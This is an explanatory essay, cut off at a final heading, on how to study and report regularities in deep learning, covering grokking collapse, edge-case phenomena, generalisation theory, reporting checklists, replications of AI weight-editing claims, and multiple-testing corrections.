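The small experiments also suggest that generalisation may not last. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained their digit classifier on 1,000 images for ten million steps, far longer than usual. Test accuracy peaked after about one million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this late collapse anti-grokking. Their 2026 paper also reports it for modular addition. Chance for ten digits is 10%, so the digit classifier stayed well above it, although the abstract describes the fall as a return to chance.

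They want to detect the collapse without test data. Their main signal is the correlation trap, a large eigenvalue that remains after the weights are shuffled and so must come from their values rather than their arrangement. A shifted average is enough to produce one. In a 784 × 200 matrix whose entries have variance 1, moving the average from zero to 0.2 produces an eigenvalue of roughly 9, well above the Marchenko–Pastur edge of 2.3.

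The second signal is α, which other tests have found to be an unreliable guide to model quality.

| Digit classifier | Before generalisation | Peak test accuracy | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average α | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Traps, first layer, no weight decay | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Traps, second layer, no weight decay | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Traps, first layer, with weight decay | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Traps, second layer, with weight decay | 0 | 0 | 1 |

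Unlike the traps, other proposed progress measures, such as the share of inactive neurons, did not clearly identify the fall in test accuracy, though they followed the rise. However, traps also appeared in the network with weight decay, whose test accuracy dropped only slightly. A trap is therefore not a reliable sign of collapse, though a large number might be.

α is less consistent. In 2025, Prakash and Martin considered it sufficient to distinguish all three phases, and in 2026 they made it the secondary signal. For modular addition it rose after the collapse instead of falling. It is also uncertain whether α gives any warning, because the first paper has it dropping below 2 just before and during the collapse and the second has it dropping just afterwards.

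Martin develops WeightWatcher, the software that computes both signals. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but an independent test would be valuable. The test should set the thresholds in advance and include many networks that never collapse.

The 2026 paper also finds an unusual number of layers with α below 2 in two large open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and suggests that these layers may harm performance in unpredictable ways. Nobody has shown that either model went through a collapse. The digit classifier trained on 1,000 images for ten million steps in batches of 200, so it saw each image about two million times, which is far more repetition than in pretraining.

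### A claim with stated limits

Another recent measurement, from *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (Sun, Mo and colleagues, 2026), shows how to report a toy result without overstating it. The paper treats a network's activations as a cloud of points and connects points at larger and larger distances. Loops form and later fill in as the distance grows. The total persistence is the sum, over all loops, of the range of distances for which each one lasts.

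They compared this number before and after generalisation in 12 small transformers trained on modular addition and multiplication. It fell in ten runs and rose in two, by 3.7 and 4.5. The average change was −35.2. If rises and falls were equally likely, ten or more falls would occur about 2% of the time.

The team reports the two exceptions and does not claim that the falling persistence causes generalisation. They restrict the result to modular arithmetic and say they have not shown that it holds once the activations are scaled to the same size. This last limit matters because halving every activation also halves the persistence without changing the shape of the cloud. Weights often shrink during grokking, so a change of scale alone could explain the whole effect. Repeating the measurement on rescaled activations from the same 12 runs would show whether it does.

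## Choosing which regularities to study and which explanations to accept

Grokking has attracted years of research, although it may never affect anyone who trains a large language model. Whether this was a good use of effort depends on what researchers hope to gain from explaining a regularity. Jeffares and van der Schaar want them to ask this much earlier than they usually do. Their paper is about "edge cases", by which they mean phenomena that conflict with intuition but are not prominent in practical applications. The argument goes like this:

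1. Research on deep learning is valuable to the extent that it eventually proves useful, technically or socially.
2. Several famous phenomena rarely appear in the networks that people build for practical purposes.
3. Explaining one of these phenomena in isolation therefore solves no practical problem.
4. The same phenomenon can still reveal that a general theory of deep learning is wrong or incomplete, and a better theory is useful elsewhere.

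They conclude that researchers should keep studying edge cases, but mainly to improve general theories.

### Three famous edge cases

The paper's examples are double descent, grokking and lottery tickets. The papers that introduced them had 7,272 citations in total by June 2025. At NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference, 149 accepted papers mentioned at least one of the three by name.

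Double descent concerns how test error changes with model size. Traditional statistics predicts a U-shaped curve, because a very small model misses real structure and a very large one memorises noise. Belkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that the error can fall a second time as the number of parameters grows. But the second descent is not expected with suitable regularisation, and studies of how language models and vision transformers scale generally do not show it.

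The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019, is that a large network with random initial weights contains a much smaller network that could match its accuracy if trained alone. To find the small network, they trained the large one, removed the less important weights, reset the remaining weights to their initial values and trained again. The evidence for the hypothesis is good, but this method still requires the computation of training the large network, which researchers would like to avoid. Attempts to find the small network in advance have had limited success. Frankle said in 2023 that he no longer thought people should work on lottery tickets as a research area.

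Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that attempts to observe grokking in realistic settings had failed. Muckatira and colleagues have since found the lag in small language models, but their finding does little to change this assessment.

The second premise therefore holds for these three phenomena, but Jeffares and van der Schaar chose them because they were edge cases. Of the four worked cases, only grokking is an edge case. The other three, heavy-tailed spectra, massive activations and geometric continuity, occur in large models that people use. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept in their appendix that even a narrow explanation of such regularities may be valuable.

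The evidence for the fourth premise consists of by-products of research on these puzzles. Double descent made researchers reconsider the trade-off between models that are too simple and models that are too flexible. Lottery tickets supported the idea that a small share of the weights accounts for most of a network's performance, an idea that later methods for quantisation and fine-tuning use. Prieto and colleagues found a numerical problem in softmax while trying to explain grokking, which led them to a safer version. This last benefit also counts against the third premise, because it shows that an attempt to solve an isolated puzzle can produce something general, and it is hard to know beforehand which attempts will.

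### Narrow hypotheses, broad theories and prime numbers

Jeffares and van der Schaar distinguish narrow ad hoc hypotheses from broad explanatory theories. A narrow ad hoc hypothesis accounts for one surprising observation and has no reliable consequences outside its original setting. They take the idea of an ad hoc hypothesis from Karl Popper, who criticised scientists for rescuing theories with untestable additions. A broad explanatory theory describes something general, such as how error depends on model size, and a surprising observation can support it, refute it or force a revision.

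Whether test error always follows a U-shaped curve matters to an engineer whose test error has begun to rise as the model grows. If it does, making the model larger is a waste of money, but if not, a larger model may be worth trying. An explanation of double descent is useful in this case if it helps the engineer predict when test error will fall again.

Jeffares and van der Schaar invented an explanation to show how easy it is to produce a narrow one. They rounded all of a network's parameters to whole numbers and counted the primes. In one experiment on double descent and another on grokking, both averaged over 10 seeds, the count closely tracked test performance. As a parody, they proposed that hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data make training favour prime-valued weights.

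The number of primes is a crude measure of how large the parameters are. The smallest prime is 2, so a parameter has to reach about 1.5 to round to a prime. In the grokking experiment, most parameters start at random values between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of parameters in the layer. For n = 10,000 this range is −0.01 to 0.01, so they all round to zero. The parameters grow later in training, as test accuracy rises. In the double descent experiment, larger networks also have more parameters to count.

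The prime theory is absurd, but it has several features that people look for in a good explanation. One quantity accounts for two phenomena, and the correlation is real and holds across seeds. The theory is also testable, since it implies that rewarding or penalising prime-valued weights should affect generalisation. But its inventors fitted it to curves they had already seen, and nobody has a reason to expect it to work anywhere else.

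Two simple tests would expose a spurious pattern in the number of prime weights. The first is to rescale the weights, as Mason-Williams and colleagues did to challenge spectral metrics. Rescaling can turn a weight of 0.2 into 2, a prime, without changing test performance. The second is to check different networks. In the transformers of Truong and colleagues, the weights shrank as the networks learned to generalise, so the number of primes would probably have fallen.

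Replacing "number of primes" with "size of the weights" would make the theory sound more plausible, but it could still be wrong. Jeffares and van der Schaar warn that the confounding variable may not provide much insight either. Grokking is an example, since one digit classifier generalised late while its weight norm was still growing.

### Objections to choosing by usefulness

Some people do research out of curiosity, with no practical aim. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that this is uncommon in deep learning, where most researchers want their work to be useful eventually. They cite a 2022 study by Birhane and colleagues, which found that 96% of the machine learning papers it examined appealed to performance and more than half explicitly mentioned real-world applications. What researchers say in their papers doesn't establish what is worth studying, however. The reply is a sound objection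 to researchers who promise practical benefits without considering where those benefits would come from. It doesn't apply to people who simply want to know why a pattern exists, and Jeffares and van der Schaar do not try to discourage them.

Another objection is that researchers already know all this. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that many papers still explain a single phenomenon without connecting it to anything else, though they admit that this judgement is subjective. Classifying a random sample of the papers that mention grokking would settle the matter, but counting them does not, because the count includes both narrow and broad work.

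The most serious objection is that nobody can predict which research will be useful. Jeffares and van der Schaar answer that a noisy estimate is better than a random one, and that funding bodies and individual researchers rely on such estimates all the time.

Outlier dimensions show both the strength and the limits of this answer. Someone estimating their practical value when Kovaleva and colleagues reported them in 2021 might well have guessed too low, because their importance for quantisation became clear only a year later. But researchers could already see that the outliers occurred in a model people were using. By the paper's own definition they were not an edge case, so its argument gave no reason to ignore them.

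This suggests asking where a regularity occurs before asking what it might be useful for, because researchers can measure the first but only guess the second. A regularity that occurs in practical models won't necessarily be useful. Geometric continuity, for example, is common in large language models but has no established application so far. One success picked in hindsight also cannot show how well researchers predict which regularities will be useful. To test that, they would have to rate many new regularities when they are first reported and compare the ratings with the outcomes years later.

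### Is the phenomenon peculiar to neural networks?

Another reason to be selective is that a phenomenon may be less puzzling than it looks. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary image classifiers can fit random labels. According to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 blog post about their work, one network reached 95.2% accuracy on the ImageNet training images after their labels were randomised. Theorists at the time mostly tried to predict test error from the range of patterns that a type of model could fit. By that standard, these networks should have been useless on new images, yet they did well when trained on the real labels. People use the term benign overfitting for a model's ability to fit noise perfectly and still generalise well on data with real structure.

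Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that neither benign overfitting nor double descent is special to neural networks. (The work on heavy-tailed spectra by Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues is a separate paper.) His main example is a polynomial

f(x, w) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_J x^J

which he fits by minimising

−log p(y | f(x, w)) + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

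The first term measures how badly the curve fits the data. The second is a penalty that grows with the power of x. With γ = 2, the penalty is 2 for y = x and 1,024 for y = x¹⁰, even though both curves pass through (0, 0) and (1, 1). The fit therefore uses high powers only where low powers don't fit the data well.

With 150 powers of x, this model produced sensible curves for both simple and complicated data, and it could also fit pure noise perfectly. In a separate test on three problems, Wilson compared a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty to one without it and to a quadratic. The penalised version did at least as well as the other two for every amount of data. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias because it favours some solutions without ruling any out.

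Double descent also appears in linear models. In Wilson's example, every input feature is the correct answer y plus independent noise with variance 1. When there are as many features as training examples, usually only one set of weights fits the training data exactly, and it has to fit the noise too. With more features, many sets of weights fit, and the standard method chooses the smallest. The smallest weights are spread over many features, which averages out the noise. For instance, giving each of 100 features a weight of 0.01 reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.01. Wilson traces the discovery of double descent back at least to Opper and colleagues in 1989, and notes that Belkin and colleagues themselves showed it in random forests.

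He also wants to show that existing theory covers these cases. One of the bounds he uses depends on how far someone can compress the trained model. If the compressed file has C bits and there are n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true error ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a classifier that compresses to 10,000 bits has a true error at most 26 percentage points above its training error. If a network has memorised random labels for ten classes, the labels alone contain about 166,000 bits, so nobody can compress the network much below that. The margin then exceeds 100%, and the bound correctly guarantees nothing. The formula does not include the number of parameters. Using a more refined approach, Lotfi and colleagues proved in 2022 that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on a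 standard set of small images, with 95% confidence.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that generalisation in large networks contradicts statistics. But the bound only applies once training has produced a compressible network, and it does not explain why training produces one. Wilson himself calls it an open question why larger networks seem biased towards simpler solutions. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) also describes predicting when overfitting is harmful as an unsolved problem beyond least squares. Simon and colleagues accept that networks are biased towards simple functions, but want to know how training creates this bias.

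Researchers choosing what to study should look for the regularity in a simpler kind of model. If a linear model shows it too, an explanation that depends on attention or many layers cannot be complete, and most experiments will need much less compute. Researchers still need to check that the cause is the same in both models. For example, linear classifiers can generalise late, but not necessarily for the same reason as a transformer that learns modular addition.

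Someone who wants to know what makes neural networks distinctive should choose other topics. Wilson suggests their ability to learn useful features, their success on very different kinds of data, and mode connectivity. Mode connectivity means that a path through the space of weights often connects two separately trained networks, and the training loss stays close to zero along that path, even though the networks on it make different predictions on new data.

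### Looking for behaviour that many networks share

Simon and colleagues put less weight on immediate usefulness and advise newcomers to value understanding above benchmark scores. They expect the field to develop a theory they call learning mechanics. It would describe how overall quantities such as the loss or the sharpness change during training, much as mechanics in physics describes motion. They want this theory to start from the training rule, make numerical predictions that experiments can check, and have clearly stated limits. Eventually it should also be useful to engineers.

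They consider behaviour that appears in many different systems especially worth explaining. If networks with different architectures and data behave alike, the cause is probably something they share, so the explanation may be simpler than a full account of any one network. In one of their examples, image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

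Neural collapse shows how well this can work. Late in training, a classifier's final features for each class gather around the class average, and the averages spread out as evenly as possible. Suppose there are C classes, and each average, measured from the centre of them all, is scaled to length one. The resulting vectors add up to zero, and every pair has the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum is therefore

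C + C(C − 1)c = 0, so c = −1/(C − 1)

This gives −0.5 for three classes and −0.11 for ten, regardless of the architecture. Theorists have since shown that the arrangement minimises the usual classification loss with a little weight decay.

However, networks can also behave alike for uninteresting reasons, such as similar training (a likely reason for the usual range of α) or an artefact of the measurement (as with the "standing wave" in SmolLM2). Simon and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that the degree to which different models appear to converge on similar internal representations depends heavily on how one compares them. Shared behaviour is a reason to look for a common cause only after a researcher has ruled out a common artefact, and that cause may turn out to be the standard training recipe.

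The clearest practical success they report concerns the learning rate. Normally the best value changes with the width of a network, so engineers would have to search for it again at full size, which is very expensive. The theory writes the learning rate as

η = η₀ · widthᶜ

and derives the exponent c from the requirement that a very wide network should still learn new features. Engineers can then find η₀ on a small model and calculate η for a large one. If c = −1, for example, going from a width of 256 to 4,096 means dividing the learning rate by 16.

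*Quick paper review*, a critical response posted on an AI alignment forum in 2026, accepts that there will probably be some theory of this kind but doubts that it will be broad or useful. It objects that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts that were already known. Learning-rate scaling is an exception, but experiments or a simple toy model could also have revealed it, and the engineers the reviewer talked to did not find the theory useful for language models. The reviewer also considers the programme unambitious because it does not try to discover which algorithm a particular network has learned. In a later comment, the reviewer argues that simple toy models of how networks store features have been more productive because they led to sparse autoencoders, which at least one leading AI company uses.

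The criticism that theory explains only known facts is too strong for the best examples. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size in the middle of training, the sharpness rose to the new value that the theory predicted. The criticism is fair for scaling laws, whose exponents nobody can yet reliably derive in advance. A theory can be valuable without explaining individual networks, but it is then the wrong tool for someone who needs to inspect one. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* reasonably suggests that new theories should offer either a clear insight that earlier ones lacked or surprising experimental results. After further reading, its author became slightly more optimistic about one line of the work.

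### Deciding whether to continue

These arguments lead to a few questions for someone who has found a regularity. Several are similar to items on the checklist in Jeffares and van der Schaar's paper.

1. Does the pattern survive the checks for artefacts? If not, there is nothing left to explain except the measurement.
2. Does it occur in models that people use? If so, even a narrow explanation may help someone.
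3. If it does not, which general belief could it change? Name the belief and the result that would change it. If nobody can, it makes sense to work on something else.
4. What is the simplest model that shows it? It is usually best to start there and return to larger models with a specific prediction.
5. Would the next experiment change anyone's mind, whichever way it came out? If not, it is time to write up the findings and stop.

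Curiosity is a good reason to continue after answering "no" to the second and third questions, as long as the researcher does not promise practical benefits.

### Tests for an explanation

A separate set of tests applies once someone proposes a cause. The 2026 ICLR workshop *Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning (Sci4DL)* promotes the same general approach, using controlled experiments to confirm or refute theories.

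1. Prediction. The explanation gives the right value, or the right absence, in a setting that played no part in its construction. The researcher should write the prediction down before measuring.
2. Intervention. Changing the proposed cause changes the regularity, and an equally large change to something else does not.
3. Confounders. The result remains after controlling for simpler differences, such as the size of the weights, the size of the network or the length of training.
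4. Rivals. At least one experiment gives a result that this explanation predicts and a serious competitor does not.
5. Scope. The explanation specifies where it should stop working.

Few explanations pass all five tests, and an early explanation doesn't have to. But an explanation that has passed none is in the same position as the prime numbers, however natural it sounds. The table applies the questions and tests to the four cases.

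| Case | Reason to continue | Best test passed | Main failure or gap | Stage of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric continuity | Common in large language models; might help compression | Intervention: blocking drift largely preserved continuity in a linear network | Nobody has retrained a full-size model to test the cause | Controlled in small networks and partly derived for linear ones; reproduced in large models |
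| Heavy-tailed spectra | Common in trained models; engineers use α for pruning | Intervention: the choice of optimiser decided whether tails formed in small networks | Prediction: α did not rank current image classifiers correctly | Reproduced; some control in small networks |
| Massive activations and attention sinks | Common in large language models; they interfere with quantisation | Intervention: changes to normalisation nearly removed the activations but kept the sinks | Rivals: no experiment has settled why training produces them | Controlled in models with 7 billion parameters |
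| Grokking | Changed beliefs about sudden learning | Intervention: reducing the training data made a grokked network lose its ability to generalise | Scope: no clear case in language-model pretraining | Controlled in small networks and derived for a few simple models |

It is worth finding out why heavy-tailed spectra form, since they are common and the small experiments take few resources. The claim that α measures quality has already failed on ordinary models, so more correlations from a few selected families would add little. It would be more useful to test α against a simpler rule for pruning, because engineers could act on either result.

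Engineers can already suppress massive activations without knowing why training creates them, so researchers would learn more from an experiment that distinguishes between the competing explanations than from another way to suppress them. One such experiment would be to measure the gradients in a model trained only on long contexts.

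## Reporting a regularity that nobody can yet explain

A regularity can be worth reporting long before any explanation passes these tests. Cohen and colleagues described the edge of stability in 2021 without knowing why sharpness rises. Because they gave the ceiling on sharpness as a number, 2/η, other teams could look for it in language models and develop a theory to explain it.

### What to include

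| Item | Why readers need it | Error that its absence permits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact definition of the quantity, as a formula or code | They can measure the same thing | Two teams measure different things under one name and seem to disagree |
| Models, checkpoints and data, with version numbers | Developers retrain models and keep the name | A team credits the architecture with an effect of one training recipe |
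| Number of seeds, and the spread between them | They can see how much chance contributes | One lucky run passes for a property of the design |
| Null models, including any that reproduced the pattern | They know which dull explanations are out | The method itself creates the pattern, as in the "standing wave" |
| Cases where the pattern fails | A theory has to account for these too | A quirk of one model family becomes a general law |
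| Effect size, next to the chance level | They can judge whether it matters | A tiny effect looks important because the sample was huge |
| Number of quantities, layers and models examined | They can allow for selection | The best of many chance results looks like a discovery |
| Code and raw measurements | A check takes hours instead of weeks | A bug survives because nobody can see it |
| A clear line between observation and conjecture | They can accept one and reject the other | Later papers cite a guess as a finding |

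Effect size needs particular care in this field because weight matrices are so large. The correlation between two independent 576 × 576 matrices has a standard error of about 0.0017. A correlation of 0.005 is therefore almost three standard errors from zero and statistically significant, yet it accounts for only 0.0025% of the variance.

The cases where a regularity fails are often the most useful part of a report, though they are easy to leave out. Jeong and colleagues reported Gemma-3-12B as an exception to geometric continuity, so anyone with a theory of geometric continuity can test it on that model.

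### A good report and a poor one

The following report is about an invented regularity in two invented model families, Alder and Birch.

> In Alder-1B, a 24-layer language model, the Down matrix of layer 16 has an unusually small norm. We measured the norm of each Down matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and divided it by the average norm in the two neighbouring layers. After training, this ratio averaged 0.81 at layer 16 over ten seeds (range 0.78 to 0.84). In layers not next to layer 16, it was between 0.96 and 1.05. Before training, it was between 0.99 and 1.01 everywhere. We noticed the dip in seeds 0 to 4, then checked seeds 5 to 9, which all had it. Alder-300M (three seeds) and Birch-1B (one seed) showed no dip. We examined seven matrix types with three statistics each, and only this combination showed a dip. We do not know the cause. The learning-rate schedule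 may be responsible, but we have not tested this. Our code, measurements and checkpoint list are public.

Here is a poor version of the same finding:

> Large language models compress information about two-thirds of the way through the network. We discovered this "neural hourglass" in the weights of Alder-1B. The effect is highly significant (p < 0.001) and emerges during training, which suggests that the model learns to discard irrelevant details. Similar bottlenecks probably exist in all transformers and may explain why they generalise.

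The poor version replaces the measurement with an interpretation that the measurement doesn't support. Multiplying a matrix by 0.81 makes its outputs 19% shorter, but inputs that gave different outputs before still do, so no information is lost. The p-value doesn't help because readers can't tell what the team compared. The claim about all transformers is wrong because Birch-1B has no dip.

The good version also has a weakness, but readers can find it. If Alder has Llama-style feed-forward blocks, Down acts on the Gate result multiplied by the Up result. Multiplying Up by 1.23 and dividing Down by 1.23 would then leave the function unchanged. If Up in layer 16 is larger by about that factor, the dip may make no difference to what the model computes. Anyone with the checkpoints could check this in minutes.

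### A checklist for the whole project

Jeffares and van der Schaar provide a checklist for researchers. At the start of a project, researchers should find the simplest and the most complex settings in which the phenomenon occurs, and consider how artificial the conditions have to be. During the work, they should rule out confounders such as the choice of metric or the scale of the initial weights. At the end, they should document negative and ambiguous results, explain where their findings agree or disagree with earlier work, and say which claims are empirical, theoretical or speculative.

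The checklist has no separate questions about seeds, effect size or the number of patterns examined, which are worth adding. Many seeds are not enough on their own, since the pattern in the parody about prime-valued weights held across ten seeds.

Jeffares and van der Schaar also want shared, high-quality code that reproduces known phenomena. Phenomena often have to be reimplemented for each new paper, which wastes time and introduces errors. They suggest that conferences and journals give more credit to purely exploratory studies.

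### Where to publish

The 2019 workshop on deep learning phenomena was an early venue for work that carefully described a phenomenon without fully explaining it. Jeffares and van der Schaar list three successors from 2024, one at each of the main machine learning conferences. One of these was on scientific methods for understanding deep learning, and ICLR 2026 has a workshop of the same name.

The workshop series *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, which began at NeurIPS in 2020, accepts negative results. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested. It does not require a new method or a record score.

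Short informal notes suit observations that are too small for a paper. Petrov and colleagues described weight banding in a short article in the online journal *Distill*, part of a series on the inner workings of image classifiers. Anthropic's interpretability team posts brief updates on preliminary work, and many independent researchers post on the AI Alignment Forum.

A public notebook is even more informal. The Wolfram Cloud notebook on trained and untrained networks still contains an aborted output, a question mark after the claim that the rank of the weight matrices falls during training, and a reminder to repeat a plot after dividing by the total norm of the weights. It is clearly not a finished result, and readers can rerun the code with the same seeds.

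Researchers without much computing power can test a pattern on models that others have trained for such research. Pythia has 154 checkpoints for each model, and all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order. A later extension, PolyPythias, added more seeds for the smaller sizes. MultiBERTs provides 25 versions of BERT that differ only in their seed. With these suites, researchers can find a pattern in some seeds and confirm it in others using little computing power. But the models are small by current standards, so a pattern absent from them may still occur in larger ones.

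### Publishing early or waiting for a mechanism

The best argument for publishing early is that a mechanism may take years to find. If Cohen and colleagues had waited for one, theorists would not have had precise measurements to work on. Requiring a mechanism can also tempt people to attach a weak explanation to a good observation.

The main drawback of reporting patterns that nobody can yet explain is that some will be false. Each false one takes up other people's time, and some readers will remember the claim but never see the correction.

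Vivid names can mislead readers when they suggest a cause. "Standing wave" suggests that neighbouring layers push against each other. A dull name such as "correlation of −0.5 between successive layer differences" would have led readers to the calculation that explains the pattern. "Edge of stability" is a better memorable name because it refers to a boundary that anyone can compute.

On balance, it makes sense to publish a regularity before anyone has explained or named it, but only after comparing it with null models. One such comparison, shuffling the layers of a small model, takes only minutes.

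### Weight-space programming: a claim and its checks

A claim published on 2 November 2026 shows how quickly others can check an early report. It concerns an ability of language models rather than a pattern in weights, but the same questions apply. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), a blog post from MIT, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read, repair and write the weights of other neural networks without a training loop. Given only the printed weights of four small networks, Astra named the game each had learned to play. It also repaired a network that had never got a simulated car over a ramp.

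The largest claim was about Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model. After Astra changed 0.016% of its weights, its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The unedited model tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens, as its developer's documentation warns. The edit greatly reduced this repetition.

News coverage on the same day carried the headline *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026). Astra had removed an obstacle, but the comparison suggests that it had found the specific cause of weak mathematics. The same method could not improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely gets stuck in loops.

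In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of code to plot the size of the first-layer weights as a heat map. The inputs corresponded to squares on the game board, with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and Goedecke thought most of the games were easy to recognise from the plot. The original post did not include this baseline. On 5 November, in *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) separated the well-measured results from those that rested on three or four correct answers. Maier also pointed out that Takehi and colleagues had not compared the Qwen edit with simpler ways to stop loops, such as different sampling settings.

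Maier gave them credit for releasing complete logs and the exact edit. This allowed Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, to reconstruct what Astra had done. Astra wrote four pairs of texts, one looping and one productive, and took the average difference between their residual streams as the "loop direction" u. It then changed selected columns w of the Down matrices in two layers:

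w ← w − α(u·w)u

With α = 1, the column no longer adds anything along u. Astra used α = 6, so a column that used to add 1 along u now adds −5. In a test on practice problems, removing u from every column in the two layers raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, while removing a random direction instead raised it only to 12.5%.

Barry noticed that choosing the columns and amounts is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The change should push looping tokens away from u by at least a set amount, hardly affect productive tokens, and be as small as possible in total. A solver took about a minute per run, while Astra had spent about eight hours on this step.

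In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated all eight original experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on newly trained networks. Kundu wrote the grading rules before each experiment and added controls such as untrained networks. The Qwen experiment used the original model and sampling settings. Claude improved the score in a different way, by lowering all the output scores and making "Wait" less likely and the token that ends the reasoning more likely.

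Lowering all the output scores has the same effect as changing a sampling setting. A model picks each token at random after dividing the scores by a number called the temperature and applying softmax. Since

s·z/T = z/(T/s)

multiplying every score z by s = 0.68 at temperature T = 0.6 is the same as raising the temperature to 0.88. (It also strengthens a penalty on tokens that have already appeared.) Kundu tested this part of the edit separately. IFEval in the table is a test of following instructions.

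| Tested by | Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Weights changed | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barry | Unedited | 0 | 7.0% | 22.9% |
| Barry | Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Barry | Linear program, using Astra's u | 16,291 | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| Kundu | Unedited | 0 | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Kundu | Claude's best edit | 6,144 | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| Kundu | Temperature part of that edit only | 1,024 | 20.9% | 52.2% |

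The large gain in mathematics is therefore real. Temperature accounts for only 28% of it in Claude's best edit, but for nearly all of that edit's gain on IFEval. Maier had found this kind of comparison missing.

The results also show that a successful intervention is only limited evidence for a cause. In Kundu's tests, the unedited model finished only 6.7% of its answers, all of them correct, so almost anything that helps it finish will raise the score. Astra and Claude edited different parts of the model and both succeeded. Astra's success shows that its edit works, but not that the loop direction is the only or even the main cause of the loops.

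The claims about reading weights held up less well. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks and always found the main copying head in small language models. But when Kundu asked what language these models had learned from, Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, although ten of those runs used models trained on Python code or romanised Japanese. Astra had been right six times out of six on similar models.

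Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested the reading claim with image classifiers, also using Claude Opus 5.5. In one test, Ahmed changed the order of the outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Claude correctly found which outputs belonged together but assumed the usual order, so all nine class pairs it interpreted were wrong. Most of Ahmed's results come from single runs. Neither Kundu nor Ahmed tested Astra, so their results narrow the claim but do not refute it.

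Other researchers did not wait for these checks. In the same month, *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) already cited two new benchmarks and nine follow-up studies in fields including robotics and medical imaging. If the reading claim had been entirely false, several teams would have built on it before anyone found the error.

### What preregistration can and cannot fix

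Researchers preregister a study by writing down the hypothesis, the measurement and the decision rule before they see the data. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend this for work on phenomena. Preregistration helps because researchers have many choices to make. With three metrics, four checkpoints and two ways of averaging, they can run 24 analyses. If the analyses were independent and there were no real effect, the chance of at least one giving p < 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%.

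Researchers cannot preregister a test for a pattern they did not expect, but once they notice it, they can decide exactly how to measure it and then apply that measurement to seeds or models that were not used to find it. They can still explore without restriction, as long as the report labels that work as exploration.

In one experiment in Kundu's study, Claude wrote a network to play the game Breakout, and the rule was to score the last version it saved. That version contained an untested change and scored 0. Kundu followed the rule and kept the zero as the official result, even though an earlier version would have scored 31.7.

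The rules did not prevent mistakes in the design. Kundu added unused inputs and outputs to four control networks to hide which task each had learned, but the new numbers of inputs and outputs happened to match those of LunarLander, a common test environment. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. In another experiment, the preregistered scoring of drawings had no category for "other", so a picture of the digit 3 counted as a correct shape. Kundu reported these problems and left the rules unchanged.

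Kundu also didn't deposit the rules with anyone else, so readers have to trust the dates in the files. Registering them with an independent service would be an easy way to solve this.

### Thousands of patterns and too few corrections

Kundu's ten experiments took 193 runs and cost $83.38 in Claude fees, not counting computing time for the networks. At such prices, one person can have an AI system examine thousands of possible regularities, which will turn up more real patterns but also many more false ones.

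Suppose a system tests 1,000 patterns, of which 20 are real, and each test detects a real pattern 80% of the time. If the system reports every pattern with p < 0.05, it will report about 16 real patterns and 49 false ones, so about three-quarters of the patterns it reports will be false.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.00005. It makes even one false discovery unlikely but misses many real patterns. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and aims to limit the share of false discoveries to a chosen level q. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

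p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/m

where k is its place in the list. That pattern and all those before it count as discoveries. For the p-values 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.60 with q = 0.05, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The procedure accepts the first four patterns, while Bonferroni accepts only the first.

Retesting on new data is often a better remedy. If the researcher retests the 65 reported patterns on fresh seeds, about 13 real ones and 2 or 3 false ones will pass, and the share that are false will fall from 75% to about 16%.

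A correction works only if researchers count every test, including those that an AI system ran but did not mention, so they should keep and publish the full log. They also have to count independent cases rather than runs. In Kundu's experiment, Claude correctly identified from the weights alone which of two language models habitually agreed with the user in six runs out of six, which would happen by chance once in 64. But the experiment used only three pairs of models, with two runs per pair, and both runs on a pair led to the same answer, so the result is better counted as three correct answers out of three, which would happen by chance once in eight.

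Ten agreeing analyses by one AI model are not ten replications, because the same artefact can appear in all of them. Fifteen runs of Claude agreed on "English", for example, but they don't count as fifteen independent results. Correcting for multiple tests won't catch an artefact that appears every time, because it only accounts for chance findings.

### When to tell the developer first

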